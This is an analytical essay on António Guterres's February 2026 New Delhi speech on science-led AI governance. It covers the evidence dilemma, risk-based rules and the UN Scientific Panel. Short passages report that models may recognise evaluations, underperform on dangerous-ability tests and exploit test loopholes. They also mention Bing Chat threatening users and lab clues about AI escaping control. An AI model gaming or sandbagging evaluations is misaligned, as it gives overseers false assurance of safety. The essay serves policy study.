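# António Guterres's New Delhi speech on science-led AI governance and human control, February 2026

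## What Guterres said in New Delhi and where he said it

On 20 February 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave a six-minute speech in New Delhi on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He argued that AI is developing faster than anyone understands it, and that countries need a common scientific account of it before they can write sensible and compatible rules. He also wanted people to keep control of AI systems in practice, not only on paper. He spoke at a side event on "The Role of Science in International AI Governance", during the India AI Impact Summit. AI governance means the laws, technical standards and institutions that societies use to steer the development and use of AI.

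### The summit and the speaker

India's summit was the fourth in a series of yearly meetings on AI policy. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Seoul followed in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and the next will take place in Geneva in 2027. The New Delhi meeting was the first in the global South, a loose name for developing countries, and the organizers set its agenda with those countries in mind. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, lists seven working groups, on subjects such as skills, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI. One group covered science, but it dealt with using AI to speed up research, whereas Guterres came to talk about using research to govern AI.

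Few people expected firm commitments from the summit. The Star's *Call for ‘human control’ of AI*, an AFP news agency report, attributed this to the summit's broad focus and vague promises at earlier meetings. In the end, 88 countries and international organizations endorsed a closing declaration.

Guterres's speech could not bind anyone, because the Secretary-General has no power to make law. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organization's "chief administrative officer", and the UN's page about the post also describes the holder as a spokesperson for the world's poor and vulnerable. The holder may bring threats to peace before the Security Council and can propose, convene and persuade, but member states decide. Critics cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?* say the Secretary-General is beholden to the Security Council's members,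 above all the United States, historically the UN's largest funder.

Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, took office in January 2017. In remarks that the United Nations published in March 2026, he described himself as an engineer and a longtime politician. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council had not agreed on a successor by early December, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). His successor will inherit the two institutions he promoted in New Delhi.

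The General Assembly, the UN body in which all 193 member states have a vote, created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). The Panel consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for member states. Guterres proposed the experts and the Assembly confirmed them. The Global Dialogue is a forum where states discuss AI policy, with companies, academics and civil society taking part. Under the plan that the UN announced in 2025, the Panel presents its annual reports at the Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Guterres wants AI to serve the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN members adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030, such as ending hunger and widening access to schooling.

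### The address of the day before

Guterres gave two easily confused speeches at the summit. On 19 February, he spoke at the opening ceremony about who controls AI and who can afford it. In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres (2026) said that a handful of countries could not decide the future of AI and that it should not be left "to the whims of a few billionaires". He called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of a company that takes in more than $300 billion a year. The UN's main website lists the same address as *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* and misdates it 18 February.

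Guterres mentioned neither the billionaires nor the fund in the side-event speech. When he launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, in remarks on the United Nations website, he had divided the work into three pillars of policy, science and capacity. The opening address focused more on capacity, and the side-event speech more on science. In both, he presented the Panel as a cure for hype and fear and said that common safety measures or tests would let AI products cross borders more easily. UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026) is one of the few accounts that distinguish the two speeches.

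### The side event

The host, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, opened the session with its premise: "We cannot govern what we do not understand." Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) carries an automatic transcript of the whole session. Guterres spoke first. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was running late, so the second slot went to Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI. Smith followed. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, then moderated a panel of four:

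- Soumya Swaminathan, former chief scientist of the World Health Organization
- Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras
- Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser
- Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, gave the closing remarks.

Nobody on the stage argued against the plan. Bengio and Ravindran sit on the Panel, Gill works under Guterres, and Smith promised the UN Microsoft's "full energy and resources". Elsewhere at the summit that day, however, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI.

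### The speech in order

In a speech of about 650 words, Guterres warned, "We are barreling into the unknown." He said AI was advancing faster than the world could understand it, "let alone govern it", and that no nation could grasp its implications alone because it crosses borders. He argued that governments needed to base policy on facts they could trust and share, not on guesswork, hype or disinformation.

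He then introduced the Panel as the first part of the UN's response. It is meant to close what he called the AI knowledge gap, so that countries with little AI expertise can act with the same clarity as those with a lot. It would work on a fast track and deliver a first report before the Global Dialogue in July. Its analysis would help member states "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination" and adopt policies that curb AI's harms without stifling progress.

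Guterres said that once governments know what AI systems can and cannot do, they can move from "rough measures" to "smarter, risk-based guardrails" that protect people and give businesses clarity. He said science-led governance is "not a brake on progress" because it shows where AI can do the most good soonest. He added that it gives early warning of problems, including risks to children, effects on labor markets and manipulation at scale.

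Guterres said that international cooperation is difficult at present, with trust strained and technological rivalry growing, and that "without a common baseline, fragmentation wins". By fragmentation he meant countries and regions working under incompatible policies and technical standards, which would raise costs, weaken safety and widen divides. If countries agreed on how to test systems and measure risk, the result would be interoperability, meaning that a test or approval obtained in one country would be accepted in another. A start-up in New Delhi could then use shared benchmarks to expand abroad.

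Guterres turned to human control only in the last minute or so of the speech, saying, "Our goal is to make human control a technical reality, not a slogan." He asked for meaningful human oversight of every high-stakes decision in justice, health care and credit, and for clear accountability, so that nobody can pass responsibility to an algorithm. He said people must be able to understand how decisions are made, challenge them and get answers. He closed by asking for less hype and fear, and more evidence.

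### Variant wordings

Several versions of these lines are in circulation. UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) quotes the speech at length and agrees almost word for word with the Digital Watch transcript where the two overlap. It also corrects the transcript's worst error. The software transcribed "in justice, health care, credit" as "injustice, health care, credit", which removes the courts from the list. The transcript also has Guterres saying that science "transcends decision-making", which is almost certainly wrong too, since he insisted a few minutes later that the decisions belong to people.

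UN News wrongly placed the Global Dialogue in May. Guterres said July in both speeches, and the meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

In the transcript, Guterres says "Science informs, but humans decide". UN News quoted only the first two words. Voice&Data, an Indian technology publication, printed "Science can inform us, but humans must decide". Its version lists the protection of human rights among the requirements of human control and omits justice, health care and credit. Guterres mentioned human rights earlier, in the passage on guardrails, so the Voice&Data quotation looks like a condensed paraphrase. It may have come from an official release, since an Indian government notice, NeGD's *AI Governance Must Be Firmly Rooted in Scientific Evidence and Human Rights*, opens in nearly the same words as the Voice&Data report. The added "must" slightly changes the sense, because Guterres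 now demands a division of labor that he describes in the transcript as if it were settled.

AFP made a more serious change. In its report in The Star, AFP wrote that the Panel aims to make human control a technical reality, but Guterres called this "our goal". The Panel assesses evidence for governments. Securing human control of AI would be a job for those governments and the companies that build the systems.

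### The argument in seven steps

Without the rhetoric, the speech comes down to this:

1. AI is developing faster than people's understanding of it, and no country can work out its effects alone.
2. Policy that serves people needs facts that countries trust and share.
3. The Panel can supply those facts as a shared baseline, a common account of what AI systems can do and what risks they carry.
4. With a shared baseline, governments can write risk-based rules, which are stricter where a use of AI could do more harm, and can agree on common tests.
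5. Without one, countries drift into incompatible rules, at a cost in money, safety and equality.
6. Science informs policy, but people decide.
7. Human control of AI has to be real, and that takes human oversight, clear accountability and the means to challenge a decision.

Step 1 is a claim of fact, and Ravindran gave an example from the stage. He said India's government wants to pay attention to AI's effects on young people, but the stories of children becoming dependent on chatbots come from the West, and he knew of no adequate evidence on whether the same is happening in Indian cities or villages. The second half of the step is stronger than Guterres needed, because his argument holds as long as countries learn more together than apart.

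Step 2 combines the value that AI should serve humanity with the claim that shared facts lead to better policy. Hardly anyone disputes the value. Bouverot gave the session's best illustration of the claim. She said governments have to think about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, if AI is going to end most jobs, but should spend on training instead if it is going to transform 80 percent of jobs. A government that relies on the wrong forecast will therefore fund the wrong policy. Smith similarly said that people argue over solutions because they never agreed on the problem.

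Steps 3, 4 and 5 are predictions. The Panel had not yet met when Guterres spoke, and Bengio cautioned the same audience that AI researchers disagree about what to expect and even about how to interpret the existing science. The Panel kept to its timetable, publishing its first report, the Preliminary Report, on 1 July. In his remarks at the launch, Guterres said the Global Dialogue was still to come, "next week" (United Nations, 2026).

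Either of steps 4 and 5 could be true without the other, although they read like hopeful and gloomy versions of one prediction. Common tests might help the start-up in New Delhi even if countries could have aligned their rules without a UN panel. Governments that agree on every fact may still write incompatible rules because they want different things. Evidence that common tests are useful therefore supports step 4 but doesn't settle whether step 5 is true.

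Step 6 and most of step 7 are value judgments that do not follow from the first five steps. A government could accept everything the Panel reports and still let software decide who gets a loan, or it could insist on human judges without reading the Panel's work. Step 7 does contain one claim that can be tested against evidence, which is that oversight, accountability and a right to answers together amount to control.

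Guterres called that control "technical", yet the three things he asked for are largely matters of law and organization. Sood gave a more technical example, saying that the designers of India's digital identity and payment systems built governance into the technology itself. Guterres gave no comparable example. He named decisions in courts, clinics and banks, which a judge, a doctor or a loan officer could in principle review one at a time. He did not mention weapons or AI agents (systems that plan and act toward a goal with little human involvement).

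## Hype, fear and deciding before the evidence is complete

Guterres began his speech with "We are barreling into the unknown" and ended it by asking for less hype and less fear. The opening line claims only that AI is moving fast and that nobody knows where it is going, so it need not be an example of the fear he wanted less of, though a skeptic might call it one. Still, when a government has to make a decision, a minister who takes the opening line seriously will want to act before things go wrong, while one who prefers the closing line may want to wait for better evidence.

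### Hype, fear and precaution

Hype and fear, as used here, are beliefs that go further than the evidence supports. Hype overstates what AI can do or how much good it will bring, and fear overstates the harm. A person can feel excited or frightened about AI without holding either kind of belief, because the evidence may support their view.

Whether a belief is hype also depends on when it is held. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, gives examples such as claims that AI systems understand language, have general reasoning or are even sentient. It traces such claims to faulty tests, badly built data sets and sometimes outright deception. Part of that list is now out of date. By February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) could report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading AI systems had achieved gold-medal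 performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. People who credit AI with mathematical reasoning today have evidence that did not exist a few years ago.

Taking a precaution doesn't require believing that the harm is likely. A homeowner who thinks a fire is unlikely still buys insurance, because a fire would ruin her and the premium is small by comparison. A government can reason the same way about AI without exaggerating the risk. Anyone who calls its precaution fearful has to show that the government overstated the odds or the damage, or that the measure's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and not just that the harm is unproven.

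Guterres's slogan leaves out the opposite mistake, complacency, in which a belief is weaker than the evidence for it. He did allow for it earlier in the speech, when he said that policy should not be a bystander to harm, but audiences are more likely to remember the slogan. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy, offered another slogan at the same session. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UN Bets on Science to Steady AI Governance* (2026), she quoted the physicist Marie Curie to the effect that nothing in life is to be feared and everything is to be understood. Curie's own death is a reason to doubt this advice. She died of a blood disease that years of exposure to radiation had probably caused, and some fear of radiation before its dangers were understood would have helped her.

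### Facts first, and the evidence dilemma

The case for putting facts first is that guesswork, hype and disinformation produce false beliefs about AI, and a rule based on a false belief will probably miss its target and may do damage of its own. Governments should therefore establish the facts before writing rules. Guterres put it more bluntly in July, in a quotation on the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand."

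Governments sometimes have to govern what they do not understand, as they did in the pandemic. Soumya Swaminathan, who was then chief scientist of the World Health Organization, said at the side event that her colleagues reviewed a couple of hundred publications a day and made recommendations on the best evidence they had that day. In the Digital Watch transcript, she says that policymakers sometimes have to act before the evidence is in because they can't wait, but that they must then call for the missing evidence in their policy and change the policy when it comes. She also admitted that some of the WHO's advice suited rich countries and not poor ones, and that critics were right to say so. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that she stressed adaptability over speed, which omits her point that policymakers sometimes can't wait.

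Guterres probably meant something milder, that governments should use the best facts available and keep improving them. Few would disagree, but this leaves open when the facts are good enough to act on. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes this problem, the evidence dilemma, as one of timing. Policymakers need evidence to make informed decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide. A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described risks on both sides. Governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Their version is better because the Panel's mentions only the danger of being late.

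Yoshua Bengio, who leads that group and co-chairs the Panel, had already answered the facts-first argument at the side event, minutes after Guterres made it. He said scientists should report where the evidence is strong, and also where they only have "clues that matter". If a harm would be catastrophic, he said, policymakers should pay attention to the clues even without proof that it will happen. He compared this to climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes hard to stop. Scientists cannot tell from past data whether a particular tipping point lies ahead, and they have no past data on machines that might be smarter than people.

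He also explained why clues about a technology's effects appear before studies do. A study of how people respond to a technology takes months to run and more time to write up, and the political debate starts only after that. His example was the psychological effect of chatbots on their users, which hardly anyone had expected. By February there were plenty of anecdotes, but studies had only begun to appear. Since the details will keep changing, he wanted governments to adopt high-level principles that don't depend on them, and engineers to build safeguards that work inside deployed systems.

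People can find clues for almost any disaster story, and a government that investigated all of them would have no attention left for anything else. But Bengio asked only for attention, which is a much smaller demand than a ban, and something counts as a clue only if it makes the harm more likely than it seemed before.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes at some length. They write that it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They may well be right that any single figure is spurious, but a government that waits is also assuming a probability without stating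 it.

### Why measurement lags behind the technology

The delay comes partly from slow studies and partly from evaluations, the structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves.

AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessors check the maker's claims. It writes in the United Nations' Preliminary Report that without similar checks for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

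Benchmarks, the standardized tests researchers use to compare models, also have problems. Questions and answers that circulate on the internet can leak into a model's training data. The model may then repeat a memorized answer, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a similar question. Testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. Other benchmarks have become so easy that every leading model gets nearly everything right, and the scores no longer show which model is more capable.

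Models may also recognize when they are being tested. A model that does could behave well during the test and differently afterwards, or score low on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions to do so. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. AI agents add to the difficulty because methods for testing them are still underdeveloped.

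These faults do not cancel out, because they can overstate or understate a model's ability but mostly understate its danger. Leaked questions make a model look more able than it is, which feeds hype, while a saturated test hides progress by the strongest models. A model looks safer than it is when it recognizes a safety test or when its company shares only favorable results.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for general-purpose AI, gives an idea of how fast AI is improving. By the Panel's count, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, said at the launch on 1 July that the figures ran through May and already felt old. They were more than five months old by 9 November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported improvements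 in coding, reasoning and vision. Scores on other tests also rose quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score went from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The Panel also cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if researchers take a year to run and publish an experiment on the best model available at the start, the best models at publication can handle such tasks about three to eight times as long. Even a flawless experiment may therefore describe technology that is no longer in use.

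High scores do not show that AI can do a job. Casper and colleagues cite research that found many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A government that watches only the scores will learn that models are improving long before it learns how the improvement affects people.

The Panel suggests three ways to catch up. Testers can replace fixed lists of questions with live environments where a model has to carry out a task, though these are expensive and few organizations have paid for them. Researchers can look inside a model, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before answering or by training a detector on its internal activity. The written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and outsiders can use such detectors on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access. Companies and governments can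 also keep measuring a system after release, using incident reports and usage data. But there is no common standard for sharing usage data, and nobody sees what people do with models they have downloaded.

The Panel concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". That seems right for harms that build up gradually, such as dependence on chatbots. It is less convincing for sudden ones, because monitoring after release finds a harm only once it has begun.

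### A worked example

To illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose that a possible harm from AI has a 5% chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of damage to society if nobody prevented it. A rule against it would do 20 units of damage if the rule turned out to be unnecessary.

If the government acts now, it wastes the 20 units in the 95% of cases where the harm isn't real, for an expected loss of 0.95 × 20 = 19 units.

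If the government waits, it loses nothing in the 95% of cases where the harm is imaginary. In the other 5%, the result depends on whether clear evidence arrives in time for a rule to work. If the chance of that is q, the government suffers the harm with a probability of 0.05 × (1 − q), and waiting has an expected loss of 50 × (1 − q). Waiting is the better choice only if that loss is less than 19, which requires q to be greater than 0.62. A government that believes the harm is 95% likely to be imaginary should therefore still act now unless it thinks the evidence has more than about a three-in-five chance of arriving in time.

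The result rests on generous assumptions. Both early and late responses prevent the harm completely, a rule that turns out to be needed counts as free, and the government never adopts an unneeded rule after waiting. The table shows how the threshold changes when one input varies and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|
| Nothing | q is above 0.62 |
| A needed rule also costs 20 | q is above 0.61 |
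| The early rule prevents only half of the harm | q is above 0.12 |
| The harm has a probability of 10% | q is above 0.82 |
| The harm has a probability of 1% | always |

Counting the cost of a needed rule makes little difference to the choice between acting early and waiting. The quality of the early rule matters a great deal, which is why the warning from Bengio and colleagues about entrenching ineffective measures is important. If ministers understand a problem so poorly that their first rule would stop only half of the damage, the case for waiting becomes much stronger.

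The last row shows a limit to Bengio's argument about clues. With these figures, waiting is better if the probability of harm is below about 2%, even if no evidence will ever arrive in time. A catastrophic outcome therefore does not justify every precaution. The clues have to raise the probability above a threshold, which falls as the potential harm grows. If the harm were 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.02%, and people with opposite views of AI risk may both put the probability higher than that.

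Besides acting or waiting, a government can speed up the evidence. Suppose q is 0.3, so that waiting costs 35 units. If a reporting requirement costs 2 units and raises q to 0.7, the cost of waiting falls to 15, or 17 including the requirement. Acting now costs 19, so the lowest-cost policy in this example is to require reporting first and delay the bigger rule.

### The quarrel over evidence-based policy

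AI researchers disagree about that third option. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had similarly said that rules should rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had also wanted no new rules until people understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

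These positions have obvious appeal. Laws change slowly, companies and officials build habits around rules, and a bad rule can outlive the technology it was written for. Anyone who wants to restrict what others may do should give a reason.

Casper and colleagues reply that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies disclose selectively and researchers study what is easy to measure. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat took on aggressive personas and threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, although other developers could have learned from one. Casper and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers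 discount the warnings.

The paper also notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. It prints three quotations with the identifying words removed and invites readers to guess their origin. They come from 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress against the California bill. The quotations do sound alike, which shows how easily people can misuse a request for more evidence. But the letter may still have been right, since people with a good case for waiting would use much the same words.

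The paper also reports that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had 17 authors, five of whom, including a vice president at Meta, had business ties that the article did not disclose at first. This gives readers a reason to check the argument, but not to think it is false.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for instance by restricting the release of a certain kind of model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report accidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.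 They list 15 process measures, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and risk assessments by outsiders. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that companies may find the paperwork burdensome, to which they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the heaviest parts of it voluntarily. The second is that companies may fear the reports will lead to stricter laws. They answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to mean. The second answer is strong, but the first is weaker because a promise by the largest companies is little evidence of the burden on small ones, which the paper does not measure.

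This distinction resolves most of the disagreement. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and few people would describe incident reporting that way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the same article called for a registry, monitoring and incident reporting, but object that it gave regulators no particular role in them. The remaining question is whether companies should have to produce the evidence or may choose to. Companies hold so much of the information that voluntary disclosure lets those with the most to lose from it decide what the public knows. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI safety researchers from around the world agree on, was still asking policymakers to set up this kind of reporting by the leading developers.

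A demand for scientific proof favors whatever happens in the meantime, which for AI is usually release. When a drug company has to supply the proof, the demand instead delays the sale of the drug. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, therefore went too far in later calling the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

### Risk-based rules

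Guterres's own answer was risk-based rules. Under such rules, a program that screens patients for cancer might have to pass tests, keep records and report errors, while one that recommends songs might face no special duties. The European Union, for example, will require providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to report serious incidents, according to the Preliminary Report.

The idea works when the evidence is incomplete, because a risk is something that may not happen. Officials who write such a rule have to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, as in the example above, but they don't have to prove it. They then match the burden to that estimate. They can also leave low-stakes uses alone, which is what Guterres meant when he said that science-led rules would let innovation move faster.

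General-purpose AI makes it hard to decide what counts as high risk. The same chatbot can reduce a doctor's paperwork and advise a person with chest pain who has no doctor. The Panel notes that about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. A rule that sorts AI by its official purpose would miss most of these conversations, because the chatbots aren't sold as medical devices.

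Regulators can instead sort models by their abilities, but the measurement lag makes this harder. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve. Some developers now hold back models that cross a danger threshold. But the companies set these thresholds themselves, and the Panel points out that no standard test or outside check supports them.

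Until governments can test models well, they have to use rough measures such as the computing power used in training. Casper and colleagues defend this for process rules. If a computing threshold catches a harmless model, its developer only has to fill in some forms. If the same threshold triggered a ban, the mistake would be much more serious. Guterres wanted governments to understand AI first and then replace rough measures with smart ones, but in practice the rough measures may come first and produce that understanding.

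Governments and companies can also agree in advance on what they will do if a certain danger appears. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, lists such "if-then" commitments among the practical approaches to safety. They help people who disagree about whether a danger will ever come, since skeptics expect never to have to act on them. Their weakness is that the condition is usually a test result, and a model that recognizes the test may never produce the result that triggers the agreed response.

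### Jobs, forecasts and the July launch

The advice to have less hype and less fear is easy to follow when the claims are silly. It is harder with serious ones.

Evidence of AI's effect on jobs differs between countries. The Panel cites research showing that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. Someone who wants to frighten or reassure people will quote whichever result suits them. Averaging the two would be worse than quoting either one, because a loss of 7 or 8% describes neither country.

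The Panel reads the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the two results may also differ because they describe different people. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 5% of a workforce, a 15% fall among them would lower total employment by 0.75%, which is easy to overlook in a national average. Both findings could then be true of one country. A sensible American government might help young people into their first jobs without declaring that AI will end work. An Indian minister can learn little from either figure because, as the Panel says, economic studies of AI are skewed toward rich countries, large firms and formal employment.

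Brad Smith of Microsoft said at the side event that he had asked his company's Copilot software to grade famous people in the technology industry on their past predictions, and that the average grade was 25%. He concluded that nobody can predict the future and that people should study where AI is today.

This is weak evidence. Smith used an AI product to mark the predictions, and he did not say whom he had picked or how it marked them. Even if the grade is fair, it doesn't show that the predictions were too bold, because a forecast can also fail when the thing happens sooner than predicted. The Panel notes that the gold medals at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad came significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Poor forecasting should make people less sure in both directions, and it is no reason to assume that AI will stay much as it is. Governments have to forecast anyway, because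 a law that takes two years to pass will apply to the AI of two years from now. Bengio and colleagues handle this better by giving a range, in which progress until 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

The launch of the Preliminary Report is an even harder test, because the alarm came from the people who were supposed to replace it with facts. In the report, the Panel promises an analysis without undue optimism or pessimism. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, Ressa called its findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and gave three headlines: "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". Kratsios, the American science adviser, had already accused UN forums of spreading fear, and her remarks were unlikely to change his mind.

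Under the definition used here, her evidence matters regardless of her tone. Most of what she said matches the report. The Panel writes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will obey instructions, and it documents the concentration of computing power in the United States. She went slightly beyond the report when she said that progress was accelerating. Her example was the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam from 8% to 45%, but two scores show only an average speed, and at least one more point in time is needed to show acceleration. In the report's executive summary, the Panel writes more carefully that progress is accelerating "in some areas".

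She called the report a floor, arguing that 40 experts from different backgrounds move toward the center when they have to agree, so the most alarming claims drop out. That is true, but she did not mention that the most hopeful claims drop out too, which makes the report a floor for the Panel's optimism as well.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both treat it almost as a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They ask two questions where most people ask one: could AI transform society, and will slow-moving institutions hold back its effects? Many heads of AI companies answer yes to the first and no to the second. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who differ from the executives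 mainly in dreading the result. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both.

If they are right, hype and fear may rest on the same mistake about how quickly the world changes, and the truth doesn't lie somewhere between them. One person promises that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will soon cure nearly every disease, and another expects it to wreck society. Drugs still have to go through clinical trials. The three authors want people to ask how to make those trials faster, where many would just cite them as a reason to relax.

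Kapoor and colleagues are also making a forecast, and it could be wrong. Hospitals and courts change slowly, but a criminal can use AI to break into a computer network without waiting for institutions to adapt. They also see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. The day before they published, Anthropic announced that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to invest in resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and this advice holds even if they are wrong about the pace of change. A hospital is better off with good backups whether an attack comes next month or never, so its managers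 can decide without settling the argument about AI.

### When the evidence is lopsided

An even-handed call for "less hype, less fear" can mislead when the evidence favors one side. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor advised Congress to take no action without reasonably positive evidence. The advice was calm and moderate, but telling smokers then to have less fear would have meant telling them to worry less about something that was killing them.

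The same mistake occurs in the other direction. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If they are right, more people will die if an official delays the cars in order to give enthusiasm and worry equal weight.

The slogan works only when people apply it to one claim at a time. The Panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes can cause, and that it saved thousands of them from preventable blindness. The evidence for this is good, but the benefit depended on an existing network of clinics that could treat the patients the software identified. "AI prevents blindness" is therefore a fair description only where such clinics exist, and hype elsewhere. The Panel also finds that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse now circulate more often, and people need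 not fear that less for the sake of balance. Laboratory work offers some clues about whether AI will escape human control, but the probability is not settled, so precaution is a more useful word for that claim than hype or fear.

Guterres can fairly reply that he also asked for "more facts and evidence", and that facts will show which side of a question is better supported. But evidence of danger tends to come late, and from the companies with the most reason to reassure. In those conditions, a request for calm can work against a request for evidence, because a calm public puts less pressure on anyone to look for it. By July he had changed his emphasis, telling governments "do not wait" when he introduced the Panel's findings.

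## The UN scientific panel and what makes it independent

Guterres called the Panel a "fully independent scientific body" when he presented the Preliminary Report on 1 July, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. His case in New Delhi depends on that independence, because governments that distrust one another will base their rules on the same facts only if they believe that nobody has distorted the facts to suit a rival.

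The Panel's independence has to be judged against each group that could influence it. Even if it is independent of governments, it could still favor the companies whose products it assesses, the UN officials who organize its work, or the donors who fund it.

### What the General Assembly created

The idea for the Panel came from an advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023. UN member states committed to it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly set up the Panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote, according to its record.

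The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", speaking for themselves and not for a government or an employer. They assess existing research and do no experiments of their own. Each year they produce one summary report, which should be relevant to policy without recommending any. They may also issue shorter thematic briefs on single subjects whenever they think one necessary. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

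The Panel may not deal with military AI. Negotiators tightened this limit late in the talks. The UN General Assembly's draft of 24 June 2025 limited only the resolution itself to the non-military domain, which might have left the Panel some room to consider military AI. The draft of 17 July applied the limit to all the Panel's activities, and the final text kept that wording.

Excluding military uses creates some odd boundaries. The Preliminary Report excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The knowledge that would help a terrorist make a pathogen would also help an army, but a government can ask the Panel only about the terrorist. Bengio drew the same line for cyberattacks when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

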